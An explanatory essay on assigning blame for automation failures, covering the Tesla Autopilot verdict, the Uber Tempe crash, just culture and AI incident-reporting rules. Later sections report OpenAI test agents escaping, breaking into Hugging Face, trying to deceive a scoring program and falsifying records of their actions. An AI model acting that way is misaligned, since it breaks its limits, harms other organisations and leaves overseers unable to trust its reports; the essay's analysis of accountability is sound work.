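One argument is that Tesla complied with industry standards. Compliance shows that Tesla was no worse than its competitors, which is relevant to punishment. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because a whole industry can have the same latent factor. In its own brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) similarly asks the court not to create a duty to install features that are not yet standard.

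Tesla also took steps to reduce misuse, studying how attentive drivers were and refining its warnings. These efforts are evidence against the charge of indifference, but the studies also suggest that Tesla knew drivers were looking away.

The third reason, that someone else was primarily at fault, would make the weakest general rule. A supervised system is likely to hurt someone when its supervisor fails, and the supervisor will then often look primarily at fault. If that protected manufacturers, they would be safest from punishment where they relied most on human attention.

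Business groups warn that the verdict will discourage innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have a stake in the answer, and one verdict under appeal is too little evidence to settle it. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026 but could return in the next session.

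### Should bad conditions reduce the operator's blame?

Vasquez's lawyer and the plaintiffs in Benavides both relied on an argument that has three premises:

1. Under the conditions, the error was likely, so a reasonable person in the same seat might well have made it.
2. The operator did not create the conditions and could not easily have changed them.
3. Other people could have changed them at a reasonable cost.

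If all three premises hold, it seems unfair to blame only the operator, and the people described in the third premise deserve at least some of the blame.

Vasquez's lawyer said the crash "was not a question of if but when". Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Suppose, for illustration, that on one trip in 10,000 an operator looked away just as the software was about to let the car hit someone. The chance of at least one such crash in 50,000 trips is then over 99%, but an operator who drove the route 74 times, as Vasquez had by the time of the crash, would have had a less than 1% chance of being in one. At that rate, Uber should have expected a crash even though no individual operator should have. The lawyer's remark is therefore a strong argument against the company, but it doesn't help much in judging whether his client's behaviour was normal.

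To excuse her, he would have needed to show that most people in that seat would also have looked away. The experiments on complacency make this plausible for a wandering gaze but not for a planned distraction. Even then, the fact that an error is common reduces blame only if it is common because it is hard to avoid. Speeding, for example, is common, but drivers who speed could slow down.

The second premise was mostly true in Tempe. Uber had removed the second employee and switched off the car's factory automatic braking, though Vasquez did bring the phone. The third premise was clearly true, since Uber reversed both decisions after the crash. So the argument partly excuses Vasquez for losing attention, but hardly excuses her for watching the show.

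The argument applies better to the people at OpenAI who, on 27 June 2026, advised that a test run did not need to stop. The alert was ambiguous, so others might well have given the same advice. They presumably did not write the escalation rules, which OpenAI later found it could improve. The leaders who restarted the tests on 7 July had more time and more power to ask questions, so the argument's second premise is less true of them.

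*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that investigators should generally assume that a system's operators are trying to avoid failure and are using their best judgement with the information they have. This is a sensible starting point because it leads investigators to look for the information that was missing. The paper also refers to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, which attacked the industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless driving. One of the remedies was seat belts, which protect reckless drivers as well as careful ones.

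### Three objections

#### Managers have conditions too

The manager who assigned one nurse to two desks had to work within a budget, and the executive who set that budget faced competition. Both can use the same three premises to defend themselves, so an argument that excuses the nurse may excuse everyone.

The three premises apply less well to people with more authority, who can change more conditions and usually have days or months to decide, while an operator has seconds. Uber's managers, for example, could have kept a second person in the car by running fewer cars. All three premises may hold for a middle manager with a fixed budget and no say over the release date, and if they do, it is right to excuse her and look further up. The search stops at someone who had a real choice. If that choice was reasonable at the time, the condition should be repaired without punishing anyone.

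#### Nobody may end up accountable

If the nurse, the manager, the supplier and the regulator are each partly to blame, none of them may feel obliged to act. Managers in the Wharton survey disagreed about who should answer for an agent's mistakes, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

Part of the objection wrongly treats moral blame like the percentages in a damages case, which must add up to 100. If two people each know that a patient has had no blood test and both say nothing, neither is only half to blame.

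The law can also hold an organisation responsible without identifying an individual at fault. In 2024 Air Canada had to compensate a traveller whom its chatbot had misinformed, although no employee had taken part in the conversation, as IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* notes. The same article quotes a legal survey according to which responsibility for autonomous AI "must remain anchored to human decision-makers". That rules out blaming the machine but doesn't settle whether the operator or the person who approved the purchase is responsible. A company can settle this in advance by naming the person who may stop a system and the person who must approve a restart.

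#### Some acts are reckless under any conditions

Staffing does not excuse a nurse who sends an unconscious patient to the waiting room because she wants to finish early. Patients, and nurses who do their work properly, would lose trust in an account of accidents in which she could not be blamed.

Many hospitals and airlines deal with this through what they call a just culture. They judge an act by the choice behind it instead of its outcome, and they distinguish between slips, risky choices and recklessness. The table applies these categories to the invented triage desk.

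| Kind of act | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: she did not mean to do it | The nurse clicks on the wrong patient's name | Support her, and change the screen |
| Risky choice: she underestimates the risk or thinks it justified | She accepts low scores without looking up, because the queue is long and it has always worked | Coach her, and remove the pressure that rewards the shortcut |
| Recklessness: she sees a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway | She accepts a low score for a patient she can see is unconscious | Discipline |

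In McGee's crash, dropping the phone was a slip, and reaching for it at 62 mph was at least a risky choice, perhaps made because he trusted Autopilot. Vasquez's conduct is harder to classify. If she was reading work messages, it looks like a risky choice that her employer's habits encouraged. If she was watching a show, it was closer to recklessness, though uneventful trips and lax supervision may have made it seem less dangerous than it was.

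The line between a risky choice and recklessness depends on what the person understood at the time, but the people who judge this already know about the death. The experiments on hindsight suggest that they will find recklessness too often. A hospital could reduce the problem by classifying a sample of shortcuts that harmed nobody and checking whether it would have treated those nurses the same way.

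The three categories should apply to managers too, which helps with the first objection. OpenAI's executives reportedly rejected two employees' warnings about monitoring. That may have been a risky choice or a reckless one, depending on what the employees told them and what else the executives knew.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In automated systems, blaming an operator who had little control can instead protect the technology and the company behind it.

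The Tempe crash partly fits her description. Uber removed two other protections and left Vasquez as the last one, and she was the only one convicted. But she had some control, since the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped. The term better suits cases in which the operator could not have done the job, such as a clerk who has to approve 300 automated decisions an hour.

Benavides shows that the pattern is not inevitable. Jurors heard that a driver had been looking for his phone, put most of the fault on him, and still held the manufacturer liable. According to Electrek, they had seen internal Tesla evidence, which may partly explain why their judgment differed from the results of the experiments on blame, whose participants read only a short story. An operator with a weak legal position and no access to the company's files is much more likely to become the crumple zone,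 and after a plea bargain nobody will present those files in court.

*Unsafe at any AUC* warns that filters, monitoring and similar fixes can also push responsibility for safety onto front-line AI developers and customers. Even a short phrase can shift responsibility, as when Amazon attributed a deletion by its own coding agent to "user error".

### Inquiries into the agents of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials questioned the company's leaders. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after staff detected the agents' behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He also called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders reckless (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Senators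 from both parties sent the company separate queries, as the title of ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) indicates.

"Testing continued" could refer to the on-call advice of 27 June or to the restart of 7 July, which leaders approved without knowing about the message board. Recklessness requires knowledge of the risk, so Hawley's charge is hard to assess until OpenAI says who knew what on each date.

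California has filed a civil suit against OpenAI, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP based on reporting by NBC News. The state accuses OpenAI of deliberately testing risky models in an unsafe environment, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety measures. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its commercial services, and that it has since isolated its tests more strictly, tightened network access and increased monitoring.

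The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times and had made only 27 of these cases public. These are a plaintiff's secondhand allegations, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as losing control. If the numbers are right, outsiders knew of about a third of the cases, and the rest came out only because the investigators could demand answers.

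### What developers have to report

Reporting rules could produce such information without a lawsuit if they covered the right events and required companies to explain them. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any "serious incident". This is an incident in which a system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. The article matters in practice only once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply.

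California's SB 53 covers the developers of the most capable models and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

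The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the final version uses California's definition.

The fourth item on California's list, which covers deception, is the only provision in either state's law that can apply to a near miss, where no one has yet been hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow it is. The agents escaped and attacked another company, but there are no reports that anyone was hurt, so the first and third items do not apply. The second does not apply either, because the damage was hardly catastrophic. The agents did try to deceive a scoring program, and some falsified the record of their own actions. But lawyers could dispute whether a scoring program is a form of monitoring, and whether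 a test of hacking is also one designed to provoke deception. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report one of the best-known failures of the year.

#### Causes in the reports

The OECD and EU definitions of an AI incident both cover harm to which a system leads "directly or indirectly". A robotaxi that drags a pedestrian is a direct cause. A triage model is an indirect cause, or a contributing factor, if a nurse has to accept its score before it takes effect. Including indirect harm keeps companies from escaping the rules by putting a human between the model and the patient. However, the wording covers only the system's part in the harm, not the organisation's part in the system's error.

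SB 53 requires even less. A developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it in a short, plain statement. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes furthest. Signatories should supply a root-cause analysis, including what contributed to the model's output and which safeguards failed, and any related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses.

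| Rule | Near misses | Organisational conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Only if they come up in the follow-up |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only some cases of deception | Not required in California's report |
| OECD definition of an incident | No, it treats them as hazards | Not part of the definition |
| EU code of practice | As supporting data | Partly, through failed safeguards |
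| NHTSA's crash reports | No | No |
| NHTSA's order for Cruise | Traffic violations without a crash | Partly, through safety benchmarks |

The supplier would have 15 days to report the invented triage accident, and its report would be incomplete. The supplier could truthfully write that the model returned a low score, that the lactate result was missing, and that the patient came to serious harm. It might not know that one nurse was covering two desks, because she works for the hospital. It would have little reason to mention that the hospital wanted the system before winter, or that nobody had tested the model on new arrivals.

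The short deadlines help warn other hospitals quickly but leave too little time to find latent factors. The NTSB took about 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash. A regulator could do both by requiring reports in stages, as NHTSA does for crashes, with a first report after one day, another after ten, and monthly updates when there is new information. A later report, due after perhaps six months, could cover the skipped tests, the staffing, and who approved the release.

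Companies will be reluctant to write such a report if a plaintiff or prosecutor can use it against them. Sidhu and colleagues mention a proposal by Dixon and Frase for mandatory reports that would count near misses as incidents. The same worry applies there, because outsiders may never learn of a near miss unless the company discloses it. Lawmakers could borrow from just culture and protect what a company reports about its own slips and bad conditions, but punish concealment, as the authorities did with Cruise. Injured people would still need access to the underlying records, because otherwise a company could protect an embarrassing email by attaching it to a report.
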